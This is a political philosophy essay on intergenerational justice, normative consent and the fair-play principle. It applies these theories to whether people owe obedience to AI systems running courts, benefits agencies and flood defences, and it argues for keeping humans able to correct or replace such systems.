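Rawls had trouble explaining why people in the original position would choose to save for later generations. They all belong to one generation, though they don't know which. Nothing they agree on can change whether their ancestors saved, so if they care only about their own interests, they have no reason to save. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls solved this by assuming that they represent family lines and care about their descendants. The philosopher Jane English objected that he had put the conclusion into the premises. In *Political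 Liberalism* he dropped the assumption and asked them to choose a rule that they would want all earlier generations to have followed, so that someone who would like to have inherited good schools must be willing to build them for others.

This still leaves the generation that starts saving, which pays without having inherited anything. Picchio gives an example in which the numbers stand for income and wealth, and just institutions need a level of 5:

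| Rule | First generation | Second | Third | Later ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rawls's principle | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Maximin would select no saving, because its worst result is 2 instead of 1. Picchio thinks the parties should take the risk anyway, because they cannot estimate their chance of being first, they could gain a great deal, and the worst result is bearable. He also argues that they would prefer a principle requiring continual growth, which Rawls wanted to avoid. However, Mogensen says in *The good news about just saving* that Rawls's attempts at a theory of justice between generations are widely regarded as failures.

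The Charter distributes burdens in the opposite way. The generation that passes it gets a system that follows that generation's wishes, and later generations suffer if the system turns out badly. The worst result might be unbearable laws that nobody can repeal, so Picchio's reason for gambling on saving does not justify gambling on the Charter.

Rawls later argued that each generation should follow a savings principle that it would want earlier generations to have followed. If this test applies to lawmaking as well, it also counts against permanent delegation. Suppose a rule lets any generation decide permanently who makes the laws. People who wanted to use this rule could not want earlier generations to have used it, because they would then have no lawmaking power to hand over.

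### Two bequests

Most countries that come to depend on AI will probably do so without passing anything like the Charter. A hypothetical country whose institutions are already just and secure could leave its grandchildren either of two inheritances.

Under the rich bequest, AI systems run the courts, the tax office and the benefits agency, and the heirs earn twice what people earn today. The last judges and caseworkers retired before the heirs grew up. The heirs can vote to have people do these jobs again, but nobody would know how.

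Under the modest bequest, the heirs earn what people earn today. They use AI too, but the country has spent its extra wealth training and employing enough people to take over from the AI if necessary.

The just savings principle permits the modest bequest. The heirs receive just institutions and the means to keep them, and justice doesn't entitle them to be richer than their grandparents. They could complain only if the cost of the extra staff had left the country too poor to pay for its courts or protect people's rights.

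The rich bequest is harder to judge. The answer depends on whether the heirs have received just institutions, not on the money, because Rawls doesn't let people trade basic liberties for wealth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the duty as doing what allows successors to go on living under just institutions and maintaining them. These heirs may well live under just institutions, but they cannot maintain them. If the AI courts began to treat tenants unfairly, the heirs could see it happening but could not stop it.

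One objection is that every generation depends on things it can't do without. Few hospitals could manage without electricity, yet few people think our grandparents wronged us by building power stations. AI judges differ from electricity because they decide who wins a lawsuit. But heirs who can't do without AI judges might still be able to overturn their rulings, change the laws they apply and buy a different system. This dependence is much closer to our dependence on electricity, and the principle gives no clear reason to forbid it. It does give a reason to forbid a bequest that leaves the heirs able neither to replace the system nor to correct it.

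The principle also leaves open how many trained judges a country should keep in reserve and how to weigh a small chance of losing control against a large and likely gain. It doesn't require people to run the institutions themselves. In a country where judges routinely take bribes, AI judges might provide the first fair trials anyone has had. The principle could then include them in what the present generation ought to save, but that would not settle whether later generations had to obey them.

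### Whether a contract can reach across time

People usually agree on terms because each can do something for the other. Rawls admitted that this is impossible with later generations, since "we can do something for posterity but it can do nothing for us". He considered an imaginary meeting with a representative from every generation, but decided that generations who cannot cooperate could not be parties to it.

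Tremmel (2013) replies, in a way that suits Rawls's later version, that people behind the veil of ignorance choose rather than negotiate. They don't know what would benefit them in particular, so they have nothing to bargain over, and it doesn't matter that the other generations are absent. This reply preserves the principle but makes the word "consent" harder to defend, because one imaginary person's choice is even less like an agreement than an imaginary contract is.

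A theory of what generations owe one another depends on how many future people there will be and who they are. David Heyd argues in *A Value or an Obligation?* (2009) that a contract cannot settle either question, because it cannot determine who its own parties are. Arrhenius and Andersson make the related point in *Constructivist Contractualism and Future Generations* that someone must decide who "we" includes before a theory can appeal to beliefs "we" all share.

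Heyd's objection is serious for savings, because a sum that is enough for ten million heirs may not be enough for thirty million. It matters less for the power to change the law, which heirs can have or lack regardless of their number.

### People who would not otherwise exist

Derek Parfit's non-identity problem threatens the idea that the Charter could wrong its heirs at all:

1. Large changes in policy affect who meets whom and when they have children.
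2. A child conceived from a different egg and sperm would be a different person.
3. So after a few generations under the Charter, hardly anyone alive would have existed without it.
4. If these people's lives are worth living, the Charter has not made them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
5. So it has not wronged them.

The first premise is more plausible than it may sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a European Commission finding that Erasmus, a student exchange programme, may have led to the birth of more than a million babies. An AI system that made all of a country's laws would surely change more lives than Erasmus has.

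The argument doesn't apply to heirs who are already children when the Charter passes, because they would have existed anyway. For people born much later, one reply is that causing someone to exist below a decent minimum can harm her, even if she would otherwise not exist. This reply applies to an heir whom the system persecutes or leaves in poverty, but it applies to one who is rich and safe only if the minimum includes a say in government.

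Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, gives a broader reply. He starts from Parfit's example of a community that buries nuclear waste to make life slightly better for itself. Centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that gives people a disease that kills them at about forty. Kumar argues that the community wronged these people, even though none of them would have existed under the safer policy. He follows T. M. Scanlon's theory that our conduct must fit rules nobody could reasonably reject, and he holds that we judge those rules from typical positions, not those of particular individuals. On this view, we have duties to whoever comes to occupy those positions.

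An employer can owe safe machinery to whoever takes a job, before anyone has applied. Similarly, legislators could owe the people who will live in their country in 2150 the power to change its laws. If the legislators' decision to delegate authority to AI takes that power away, they have wronged a woman born into that situation. She may not be able to wholly regret the decision, since she would not be alive without it, but Kumar thinks she can still blame the people who made it.

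Martin, in *Navigating Nonidentity* (2024), objects that a real heir may lack the reason that Kumar attributes to anyone in her position. Unlike the new employee, who could have had the same job with safer machinery, the heir could not have had the same life without the Charter. Katz, in *Contractualism, Person-Affecting Wrongness and the Non-identity Problem* (2018), argues that reasoning like Kumar's shows only that an act is wrong, not that it wrongs anyone in particular.

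They may be right about complaints, but the dispute hardly affects whether the heirs have to obey. A man whose parents met on an Erasmus exchange owes his existence to the programme, but its administrators have no authority over him. Similarly, even if the woman born under the Charter can't complain that the legislature passed it, owing her existence to it doesn't oblige her to accept its laws.

She may also have complaints about what happens after her birth. Under the rich bequest, the government decides every year not to train new judges. That decision affects people who already exist, and it can leave them worse off than a different decision would have.

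### What the heirs owe

Someone could try to get from the savings principle to obedience like this:

1. A bequest is just if it follows a rule that the heirs would want their ancestors to have followed.
2. This AI system is part of a just bequest.
3. So the heirs would have agreed to it.
4. So they must accept its decisions.

Even if the first three steps are right, the last doesn't follow. The principle limits what the givers may do, and you aren't obliged to obey what you receive just because someone had a duty to give it to you. Parents might have a duty to leave the family house in good repair, but their children may still sell it.

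The best reply is that the principle applies to every generation, so the heirs must also preserve just institutions for the people after them. If switching off the AI courts tomorrow would leave the country without any courts, the heirs have a reason to keep them on for now. But the just courts they owe their successors need not be these ones, so they could train human judges and then replace the system. They may even have a duty to start that training if their successors would otherwise be unable to maintain their own institutions. None of this shows that an heir must accept a particular ruling when the system gets her case wrong.

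### Growing up and staying

Madison thought Jefferson's plan would cause chaos whenever the laws expired. He argued that people can assent tacitly to established laws, and that we may infer their assent when they don't openly dissent. Otherwise, each new member of society would have to agree expressly to everything, including majority rule. He may be right that a government would be in trouble without its young people's consent, but that doesn't show that they have consented.

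Nobody normally asks people who come of age whether they accept their government, so their silence doesn't meet Simmons's conditions for tacit consent. Under the modest bequest, a government could start asking by sending everyone who turns eighteen a letter like the one the Benefits Office could send its claimants, and silence could then count as consent. Under the rich bequest, the government would have no judges or caseworkers to offer anyone who objected, so silence would not count as consent. Heirs who cannot run their institutions without the AI have therefore lost the chance to consent to it as well as to refuse it.

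Future generations might be content to live under AI authority. In paragraph 22, Hume describes how people eventually come to see a family that seized power by force as their rightful ruler. They "willingly consent" because they think the family already has a title that doesn't depend on their choice. People who have only ever known AI judges may accept them for the same reason. If the AI system has also run their schools, their approval is even weaker evidence, because the system may have taught them to approve.

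## Normative consent and wrongful refusal

Defenders of the Charter might argue that it doesn't matter that some people never had a chance to refuse it, because refusing would have been wrong and a wrongful refusal doesn't count. This argument relies on normative consent, an idea that David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, proposed in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* (2005) and developed in *Democratic Authority* (2008).

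### The flight attendant

After a plane crash, a flight attendant who is trying to help the injured tells a passenger named Joe to do as she says. Joe refuses. Estlund thinks Joe is wrong to refuse and expects readers to agree. But if nobody can have authority over Joe without his consent, he has no duty to follow her instructions. Estlund writes "lucky for Joe, he is despicable", because Joe would escape the duty only by wrongly refusing.

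To avoid this result, Estlund argues roughly as follows:

1. Consent given in proper conditions puts a person under authority.
2. Some consent is void, for example if she gave it under threat. She is then no more bound than if she had not consented.
3. Refusal can be void too, and a refusal to accept authority is void if it is wrong.
4. If her refusal is void, she is as bound as if she had consented.
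5. So anyone who wrongly refuses to accept an authority is under it.
6. If nobody asked her, but it would have been wrong to refuse, she is under it too. Asking her would only have given her a choice that had no effect.

So Joe has to do as the flight attendant says, and so does a passenger she never spoke to. They must also obey her when she makes some mistakes, or she would only be giving good advice. Suppose she sends Joe for bandages, and he correctly believes that fresh water is needed first. Estlund thinks Joe should still fetch the bandages because she is in charge, unless a great deal depends on the water.

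Normative consent concerns what Joe ought to accept, regardless of whether he would accept it. Estlund classes it as a form of hypothetical consent, since Joe would have agreed if he had done the right thing. But in a later chapter, *Normative Consent and Authority* (2017), he calls its distinctive part "anti-voluntarist", because under it some of the choices people make have no effect.

Normative consent could therefore bind people whom the other theories don't cover, such as foreign residents, citizens who didn't vote, and people not yet born. It binds them only if refusing would be wrong and a wrongful refusal is void.

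### Whether a wrongful refusal is void

The comparison with threats gives the third step little support. Consent under threat is void because it doesn't express what the person wants, but Joe's refusal does express what he wants. Estlund relies instead on consent to slavery, which many people think is void even when it is sincere. If moral reasons can void sincere consent, perhaps they can also void sincere refusal. Nozick, who thought that people may sell themselves into slavery, could reject the comparison.

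Even if Joe's refusal is void, this may mean only that it has no effect. In *The Nullity of Non-Consent Revisited*, an article in an undergraduate journal, Hagemeier (2022) objects that an ineffective refusal doesn't establish authority. Cancelling Joe's "no" seems to leave him as if he had said nothing, which isn't consent. Estlund defines a void refusal as one that leaves a person as bound as if he had consented. But the definition can't show that Joe's refusal is void in this sense, so Estlund has to rely on the crash example to persuade us that it is.

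In many other settings, wrongful refusals keep their force, and Estlund himself gives examples. Suppose a friend who has lent you her car several times asks to borrow yours, which you aren't using, to go to the cinema. You would be wrong to refuse, but if you do, she still may not take it. Similarly, if someone breaks a promise by refusing sex, the refusal still makes it wrong for the partner to go ahead.

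William Edmundson (2011) adds the case of a rich man who wrongly refuses to give five dollars to a destitute man who needs food. If the need is desperate, the poor man may perhaps take the money, but nobody would say that the rich man had given it to him. Gopal Sreenivasan (2009) raised a similar objection.

In *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, Estlund (2011) answers that these examples are about permission. If the refusal to lend the car were void, your friend would be allowed to take it, but voiding a refusal to accept authority doesn't allow anyone to do anything new to the person who refused. Joe acquires a duty, but the flight attendant doesn't gain permission to drag him down the aisle.

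This helps with the car and the five dollars, but less with another of Edmundson's examples. A man ought to agree to help someone move into a new apartment by doing as she says, but he doesn't agree. It would be odd if he now had to follow her instructions as if he had. Estlund replies that actual agreement can still make a difference in other ways, since she would owe him gratitude only if he had really agreed. But even if he behaved badly, it is hard to believe that she can now order him to carry the piano. Perhaps wrongful refusals are void only in serious matters, in which case the passengers' injuries may explain Joe's duty better than his refusal does.

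In his 2017 chapter, Estlund suggests that people have a weightier interest in not being interfered with than in not having duties. But he acknowledges that his theory has to treat a refusal to be kissed as effective and a refusal to accept a tax on a large part of one's income as void. Where this line falls, and why, is in his words an "important unanswered question", and he says the theory needs more work before anyone should accept it.

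### Whether consent does any work

The other main objection is close to Dworkin's, that an imagined agreement adds nothing to the reasons for it. The injured passengers are the reason Joe would be wrong to refuse, and they also seem to be a reason for him to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates this worry with Sreenivasan. In *Occam's Razor and Non-Voluntarist Accounts of Political Authority*, Maring (2017) rejects all accounts of authority without consent, on the principle that we shouldn't assume more than we need. If a leader in a disaster tells people to do what they ought to do anyway, we may not need to suppose that she also has authority.

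Estlund replies that the injuries explain the authority indirectly. They make it wrong to refuse, and the wrongness of refusing explains the authority. He also thinks that importance alone isn't enough to explain authority. Even if a temple to the true god would be of great value, its builders couldn't order you to help. If a drowning swimmer shouts at you to get in and help, you have a duty to do so, but it comes from his danger, and you would have the same duty if he had only screamed. Estlund wants to explain why a command sometimes matters in itself.

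The order to fetch bandages is a good test of whether the needs of the injured fully explain Joe's duty to obey, because they would be better off if he fetched water. If their needs were the whole explanation, he should ignore the order. The duty to obey that he ought to have accepted could explain why he must still fetch the bandages.

But there is a simpler explanation. If every passenger followed his own judgement, several might fetch water and none bandages. If Joe could instead get the water unnoticed and bring the bandages a minute later, without confusing anybody, it is hard to see what would be wrong with doing so.

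Both explanations give the same answer for most of the flight attendant's orders. They differ when someone in charge demands more obedience than the emergency requires, and a government that did so would rely on the disputed part of Estlund's theory.

### A town without courts

Estlund describes a town with no courts. A dozen people say they saw a shopkeeper slip out of a rival's shop just before it burned down. For a year nobody has traded with her or protected her from attack, and she is afraid to leave her house. A private group then sets up juries of six randomly chosen citizens.

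He argues that the townspeople would be wrong to refuse the juries' authority. The lack of a justice system is a grave problem, and everyone has a duty to do a fair share to solve it. Nobody could reasonably doubt that the juries would be better than no system. The townspeople would not be wrong to refuse the authority of the local church fathers, since people could reasonably doubt that so narrow a group would judge well.

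Refusing an AI system would be wrong in the same way only if its task were grave and shared, and no comparably good arrangement were available that people could more easily accept. People would also have to have no reasonable objection to the system itself.

### A flood

Suppose a river will flood a town in two hours. There are 12,000 cars and two roads out, each of which can take 3,000 cars an hour, so everyone can escape only if half take each road. If 9,000 drivers choose the shorter southern road, 3,000 of them will still be in the queue when the water arrives. The county's emergency office has an AI system that uses river gauge and traffic data to assign each household a road and a departure time. It directs a driver named Lena to take the northern road.

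It would probably be wrong for Lena to refuse, because lives are at stake and no team of dispatchers could direct 12,000 cars in time. Disliking instructions from a machine is a weak objection when her neighbours could drown. She should go north even if she knows the southern road would be ten minutes quicker for her. She has no duty to obey if the system sends her down a road that she can see is under water.

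This argument assumes that people have reason to trust the system. Accuracy isn't enough if residents have no way to know about it. If the system failed in last year's drill, or if nobody outside the office has ever seen it tested, Lena could reasonably doubt that it would do better than drivers choosing for themselves.

Someone could explain Lena's duty by the danger to her neighbours, without mentioning consent. Edmundson imagines an old actor with a booming voice, George "Foghorn" Wilson, who starts giving orders after a plane crash. People should follow him because his voice lets them act together, not because he has authority. Estlund agrees, and says that Foghorn's leadership ends as soon as he points people the wrong way. If Lena should keep to her assigned road even when the assignment is slightly mistaken, then the emergency office has an authority that Foghorn lacks.

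### Who would have the authority

Suppose the head of the emergency office looks at the same data and tells Lena to go south, while the system still tells her to go north. If Lena should follow the head of the office, the authority belongs to the office, and the AI system is a means of exercising it, like a loudspeaker. This is the natural description when officials chose the system, can overrule it and have to answer for the result.

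Estlund's theory doesn't require authority to belong to a person, since he gives it to a system of juries. If nobody in the office could overrule the AI, consenting would mean accepting the whole arrangement, including that nobody could correct its mistakes while the water rose. That gives Lena a better reason to refuse than a dislike of machines.

Estlund's theory doesn't require an authority to be legally appointed, since a private group invented the juries in his example. If a map company had the only system that worked, residents might have a duty to follow its directions. But Estlund separates a duty to obey commands from permission to issue them, so the company could do wrong by putting itself in charge even though residents would also do wrong by ignoring it.

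### Refusing the Benefits Office

Supporting people who can't work is a grave and shared task too. Suppose the Benefits Office decides 100,000 claims a year. Each decision costs 200 dollars with caseworkers and 20 dollars with the AI system. The system would save 18 million dollars a year, enough to pay 12,000 dollars a year to 1,500 more people. The agency could argue that claimants who reject the system are refusing to do their fair share.

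But a claimant can reject decisions without review and still accept the system. If one claimant in ten asked a caseworker to look again, the reviews would cost 2 million dollars and leave enough for 1,333 more people, 167 fewer than without review. This would keep most of the saving and give claimants someone who can correct a mistake before they lose their income. Since an arrangement almost as good is available, it doesn't seem wrong to refuse the one without review.

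The answer might change if a pandemic brought in five times as many claims. If the only alternative to the system were six months without money, it could be wrong for claimants to refuse it during those months. Once the agency had cleared the backlog, it could offer review again, and claimants could again reasonably refuse the system without it.

Even then, normative consent would justify only part of what the agency wants to do. An order to repay 900 dollars is a command, so under the theory the claimant could have a duty to pay it. But taking the money from her wages and stopping her benefit are things the agency does to her. Estlund does not claim that a void refusal permits either, so the agency would need a separate justification for them.

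### For the emergency or for good

The Charter serves a serious, shared need, since every country needs laws. But people can refuse it without refusing good laws, because they could instead accept a legislature that takes advice from AI, or the milder Charter.

People can also reasonably object to a delegation because it is permanent. Like Christiano, Estlund thinks that a democracy's authority does not extend to laws that would undermine democracy. In his 2011 reply, he adds that people need space to change their minds, and sees no reason to hold a middle-aged citizen to political terms she accepted in college. That argument concerns what justifies coercion, but the same reason counts against a duty to accept an authority she could never reconsider.

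Hall argues in an Arizona State University thesis that if normative consent worked, it would bind people to whatever procedure made the best decisions, not to democracy. This would help a defender of the Charter who thinks AI would govern better, but Estlund denies that refusing a wiser ruler is always wrong, and he illustrates this with his example of the church fathers.

A defender might instead point to a permanent emergency. Suppose a low-lying country has flood gates that must move within seconds, day and night, so only an AI system can control them. Its citizens might have a duty to accept the system for as long as anyone can foresee. But if engineers invented a barrier thirty years later that people could operate, that duty would end, while an irrevocable delegation would still bind citizens to obey the system.

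An emergency can sometimes require people to accept a permanent loss, such as losing a valley to a dam. But they know what they are losing, whereas under a permanent authority they would owe obedience to commands that nobody has yet given.

A government might also create the conditions that make refusal wrong. Suppose the country once had engineers who could work the gates by hand, and the government dismissed them. Switching off the system would now drown people, so it would be wrong.

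It doesn't follow that the system has gained authority. Estlund imagines a dictator's spoiled child who orders a minister to leave the palace. The minister must go, but only because the dictator will otherwise take his anger out on the people. The child has no authority over the minister. The citizens likewise have a duty not to cause a flood, but they may still train new engineers and replace the system, even if it orders them not to.

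## Fair play and benefits nobody asked for

Flood gates protect everyone who lives behind them, including people who never agreed to them. If other people's money and work keep a woman's house dry, it may be unfair of her to contribute nothing. If it is unfair, she has a duty to contribute under the fair-play principle. That duty depends on what she received and what other people gave up to provide it, not on whether she consented or whether refusing would have been wrong.

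### Hart's principle and Rawls's conditions

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated the principle in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955). His argument can be put like this:

1. A number of people run a joint enterprise by following rules that restrict their freedom.
2. Someone else benefits because they follow the rules.
3. It is unfair to benefit from other people's restraint without showing the same restraint when the rules require it.
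4. So the people who have followed the rules have a right that she follow them too.

Hart thought fair play was a different source of obligation from promising, and that political obligation can't be understood without it. The rules may give officials the power to enforce them, but people owe obedience to one another, not to the officials.

Rawls used the principle to explain the duty to obey the law in *Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play* (1964), with added conditions. The scheme must be just and must benefit everyone in it. It must depend on the cooperation of everyone, or nearly everyone, and require some sacrifice from each person. It must also be possible to free-ride by sharing the benefits without cooperating. A person has the duty only if she has accepted the benefits, whereas Hart had written only of people who "have benefited".

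Simmons doubts that the benefits must depend on nearly everyone's cooperation. Suppose a community bans watering lawns in the evening to protect its water pressure, though it would be enough for half the households to comply. The ban is inefficient, but a member who waters his lawn while his neighbours hold back still takes advantage of them. Simmons would also drop the condition that the whole scheme be just. He thinks it is enough for each person to owe in proportion to the benefits the scheme offers her, so people with a small share owe little.

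### The public address system

Nozick rejected the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* with an example. Suppose you live near 364 other adults, and some of them find a public address system and decide to use it to entertain the neighbourhood. They post a list that assigns each person, including you, a day on which they must play records, read news bulletins and tell funny stories. By the time your day comes, other people have taken their turns for 138 days, and you have sometimes opened your window to listen and enjoyed it.

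Nozick thinks you have no duty to take your turn. You may have known all along that 364 days of entertainment from your neighbours wasn't worth a day of your time, and you may have preferred to have no system.

The example challenges Hart's third premise. Your neighbours have given up their time and you have benefited, but it doesn't seem unfair of you to stay at home. One could repair the premise by requiring the benefits to be worth more to you than your share of the work. Nozick replies that they might be worth only slightly more than that work, while other people love the broadcasts, and it is not obvious that you should do as much as they do. His more basic objection is that people can't just give you something and then demand payment. If they could, a group could throw books into your house and send you a bill. He concludes that you have to do your part only if you agreed to.

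Simmons's proportional rule addresses the complaint about equal work, but not the example of the books. Under the rule, someone who barely enjoys the broadcasts might owe an hour of work, and an enthusiast a day and a half.

### Accepting a benefit and merely receiving it

Simmons thinks Nozick's examples fail because they all concern people who receive benefits without accepting them. If a mad doctor kidnaps you and injects you with a drug that makes you stronger and cleverer, you have benefited, but you haven't accepted anything.

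This could make fair play look like a form of consent, so Simmons gives an example of acceptance without consent. A neighbourhood has polluted water, and a majority votes to dig a well. Jones angrily refuses to have anything to do with it. Once his neighbours have dug the well and paid for it, he takes water from it every night, water that nobody misses. He might even shout that he will never agree to share the costs. He clearly hasn't consented, but he is free-riding and owes a share.

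Simmons then distinguishes "readily available" benefits, which people can easily avoid, from "open" benefits, which they cannot avoid without changing how they live. If you ask the police to watch your house while you are away, you accept a readily available benefit. The safety you get from their ordinary patrols is an open benefit, as are defence, clean air and flood protection.

Simmons thinks people accept an open benefit only if they take it willingly and knowingly. They must not regard it as forced on them, they must think it worth the burdens that come with it, and they must understand that it comes from other people's cooperation. He believes few citizens meet these conditions. Some think their taxes are too high, others barely notice what they receive, and many think they buy protection from the government rather than get it through their fellow citizens' efforts. So he concludes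 that the principle of fair play gives very few people, and perhaps nobody, political obligations. By 1971 Rawls had stopped using the principle to explain most citizens' political obligations, for much the same reason.

The political theorist Richard Dagger replies that many people fall between those who passively receive a benefit and those who deliberately accept it. They use roads and telephones every day without thinking about obligations, and nobody forces them to. Dagger is right that driving on a road is something people do, unlike being defended by an army. But someone who can't get to work without the road has had little chance to decline it, so her driving is weak evidence of acceptance. It seems fairer to say that she owes something because she needs the road and other people paid for it, which is closer to Klosko's view.

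### A people who must defend themselves

Klosko thinks the public address example works only because entertainment is trivial. In his own example, a person called A lives in a small territory surrounded by enemies whose leaders have announced that they will slaughter everyone in it. The inhabitants introduce compulsory military service and other defensive measures. A finds these too burdensome and decides not to take part. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the case, the scheme has sprung up around A just as the broadcasts did around Nozick's listener, but it seems wrong for A to be safe at the others' expense.

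Klosko therefore drops the requirement of acceptance and gives three conditions under which receiving a benefit is enough:

- The good is worth the effort that the recipients have to make to provide it.
- It is a presumptive good, meaning that anyone can be presumed to want it because an acceptable life is impossible without it.
- The benefits and burdens are fairly distributed.

*The Moral Obligation to Obey the Law* gives defence, law and order, and protection from deadly diseases and natural disasters as examples of presumptive goods. It accepts that nearly everyone would choose these goods in something like Rawls's original position, but it bases the duty on people actually receiving them rather than on this imaginary choice. Dworkin's objection to hypothetical consent therefore doesn't apply.

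If he is right, the principle covers most of the people whom consent and voting leave out. A foreign resident, someone who has never voted and someone born after the scheme began all receive protection from disease, so they could all owe a share of its cost.

States also build roads, run schools and open museums, and people could live acceptable lives without some of these. Klosko's "indirect argument" for such services runs roughly as follows:

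1. People have a duty to do their part in supplying presumptive goods.
2. The state cannot supply these goods without certain other services. For example, an army needs roads, and courts need educated staff.
3. So people also have a duty to support those services, even if they wouldn't have chosen them.

This argument works well for main roads and badly for museums. Many services in between help a little with defence or public order, and if a little help were enough, a government could justify almost anything this way. The argument is convincing only for services that the state really needs.

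### Whether this is still about fairness

Simmons objects that Klosko's theory is "not really a fairness theory at all". The main difference between the broadcasts and the army is that defence matters more. If that is why A has a duty when Nozick's listener doesn't, the duty seems to come from the importance of the good rather than from fair play. Simmons therefore calls the theory a "disguised Natural Duty theory", resting on an unstated duty to help supply essential goods to the people around you.

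Klosko answers that the importance of the good only overrides the strong presumption that people should decide for themselves whether to make sacrifices, a presumption Finley (2021) attributes to him in *The Principle of Fairness and Natural Duties*. An essential good is important enough to override it, and a broadcast isn't. But A owes something because others are making sacrifices that protect A, who makes none. Klosko still based the duty on this "mutuality of restrictions" in *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits* (2014).

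To test this answer, suppose the army has 10,000 soldiers and would be just as strong without A. A duty to help supply defence doesn't easily explain why A must serve, because the others will supply it anyway. Fairness explains it easily, since A would be taking a privilege that every other soldier would also like, and this supports Klosko.

Suppose instead that A is a cousin of the enemy leader, who has promised to spare A, and that the army is short of soldiers. A gains nothing from the army and isn't free-riding, but many people would still think that A should help to prevent a massacre. That judgement comes from a natural duty, and it probably makes Klosko's original example more persuasive. So Simmons may be right that the original example involves two duties, but he hasn't shown that fairness plays no part in it.

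### What the free rider prefers

Trifan (2020), in *What makes free riding wrongful?*, defends another approach, the "shared preference view", on which free riding is wrong only when the free rider wants the same thing as the people who contribute. They would all most like to have the scheme without contributing, but would rather contribute their share than do without it. Only the free rider acts on the first preference.

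On Trifan's view, Nozick's listener does nothing wrong, because he would rather have no broadcasts than give up a day. The view also handles one of Simmons's harder cases. Willie enjoys the neighbourhood that his neighbours keep tidy at weekends, but he would rather it were untidy than give up his free time to help. Trifan's view explains why Willie isn't a free rider, though many people would call him one, and why a neighbour who would have joined in if necessary would be one.

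Brown (2023) objects that the shared preference view doesn't fit common beliefs about fairness. She gives two examples that are surprisingly hard to tell apart. Miguel likes to run at night in a park that thousands of volunteers keep safe, but he never takes a turn on patrol. Neda wakes after a storm and is delighted to find that elves have cleared the snow from her drive, but they then leave her a reasonably priced bill. Most people think that Miguel should take a turn and Neda needn't pay. Brown thinks instead that people are unfair when they are willing to let others work for their good but unwilling to return the favour. If so, Neda might owe the elves a good turn but not the sum on the bill.

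Preferences are also hard to check. A taxpayer can say that she would rather have no army, and an official cannot easily prove that she is lying. Klosko avoids this problem by presuming that everyone wants certain goods, but he then has to presume that even a sincere pacifist wants an army.

### Flood protection by people or by AI

AI raises the question of whether people who benefit from a good are also bound to accept the way it is supplied, which is easy to miss when the good is always supplied the same way. Irene lives in a town that floods, and protection is worth 500 dollars a year to her. Her share of the cost is 100 dollars if people run the gates and pumps, and 60 if an AI system does. Both keep the water out equally well. The council has chosen the AI system, but Irene would gladly pay 100 to have people in charge.

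She would pay 40 dollars more for the human version, so she must mind the AI version by at least that much. But the AI version is still better for her than no protection unless she minds it by more than 440 dollars. If she minds it by 100 dollars, she is 400 dollars a year better off with the human version than with no protection, and 340 dollars better off with the AI version.

| Theorist | What Irene owes for the AI version | Reason |
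|---|---|---|
| Hart | 60 dollars | She benefits from what other residents contribute |
| Rawls in 1964 | 60 dollars, if the scheme is just and she has accepted its protection | Living in the town may not count as accepting it |
| Nozick | Nothing | She never agreed |
| Simmons | Nothing, if she regards the AI version as forced on her | She hasn't taken it willingly |
| Klosko | 60 dollars | It is essential, worth its cost and, if the shares are equal, fair |
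| Trifan | 60 dollars | She would rather pay for it than go without |

On none of these theories does she owe 100. She would pay that for human operators, and she isn't getting them.

Klosko's conditions concern the good, its cost and how people share the burdens, so replacing a human operator with AI matters only if it affects one of these. For Simmons, how a good is supplied can matter in itself. In a passage Klosko quotes, Simmons says that something benefits a person on balance only if she doesn't mind its cost, or the manner of its provision, too much. Irene's dislike of the AI system is equivalent to a loss of 100 dollars, and it would have to reach 440 before the protection was no longer worth its price to her. She therefore benefits on balance, unless the comparison is with the human-run version she could have had.

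Finley takes Simmons to be making that comparison, which would mean a benefit is worth its cost only if people get it in the way they most prefer. Finley replies that this asks too much, and he seems to be right. One resident would prefer higher walls, another bigger drains, and Irene human operators. If each of them owed nothing because the council chose something else, they could all keep their houses dry at the expense of the few people who got exactly what they wanted.

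There has to be some limit, though, or a council could install a terrible system and charge everyone for it. The philosopher Richard Arneson requires that a scheme not be "significantly inferior" to the others available. If most residents feel as Irene does, the AI system leaves them 60 dollars a year worse off than the human version would, and their duty to pay for it is doubtful. If only Irene feels this way, the others each save 40 dollars, and she should probably pay.

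Finley also suggests that when nobody could have negotiated a price with people beforehand, they owe their fair share or the most they would have agreed to pay, whichever is less. Irene would have agreed to pay up to 400 dollars for the AI version, so she owes her fair share of 60 dollars. A neighbour who hated the system so much that its protection was worth only 30 dollars to her would owe at most 30. But Finley excludes objectionable preferences, such as racist ones, so a resident couldn't reduce what she owes by complaining that the engineer was foreign. Irene's preference isn't objectionable in this way if she holds it because she wants somebody to be accountable when the gates fail.

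The size of the fair share can change too. If the system protected Irene's street only half as well as the others, she would owe about 30. (It is less clear whose sacrifice she would be exploiting if machines did all the work.)

### Whether paying includes obeying

The council's system also orders Irene to shut her cellar drain before a storm, and later fines her 300 dollars for leaving it open, although she is sure she shut it. She may owe 60 dollars a year without being obliged to obey these decisions.

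Hart's principle requires people who benefit from a scheme to follow its rules as well as pay for it, and the rules can give someone authority to apply them. If the rules give this authority to an AI system, and the other residents have obeyed it, Irene apparently has to obey it too. But the philosopher Jiafeng Zhu questions whether benefiting from a scheme means having to follow its rules. As Tosi (2016) explains in a reply to him, the principle is meant to restore a fair distribution of benefits and burdens, and there seem to be many ways to do this, such as Irene paying extra or helping to mend the sea wall.

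Zhu's objection is strong against some rules and weak against others. If Irene leaves her drain open during the storm and water gets into her neighbours' cellars, no payment would make up for it. Everyone also has to follow the same plan, so doing her part means shutting the drain when ordered, rather than when she thinks best. The fine is different, because the town would stay just as dry if a person heard her dispute. Suppose hearings cost each resident 2 dollars a year. The AI version would then cost 62 dollars, and Irene would owe that.

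Klosko's indirect argument gives the same result. It could cover a decision by the AI system if the town couldn't keep the water out without that decision, as when gates must move within seconds. It doesn't cover giving the system the final say over fines, because the town doesn't need that.

Refusing to accept that final say doesn't make Irene a free rider either. *Kantian Free Riding* describes free riders as refusing to do their part no matter what other people prefer. Irene pays, shuts her drain and argues for a hearing. A resident who refused to do any of this because she disliked AI would be closer to Jones at the well.

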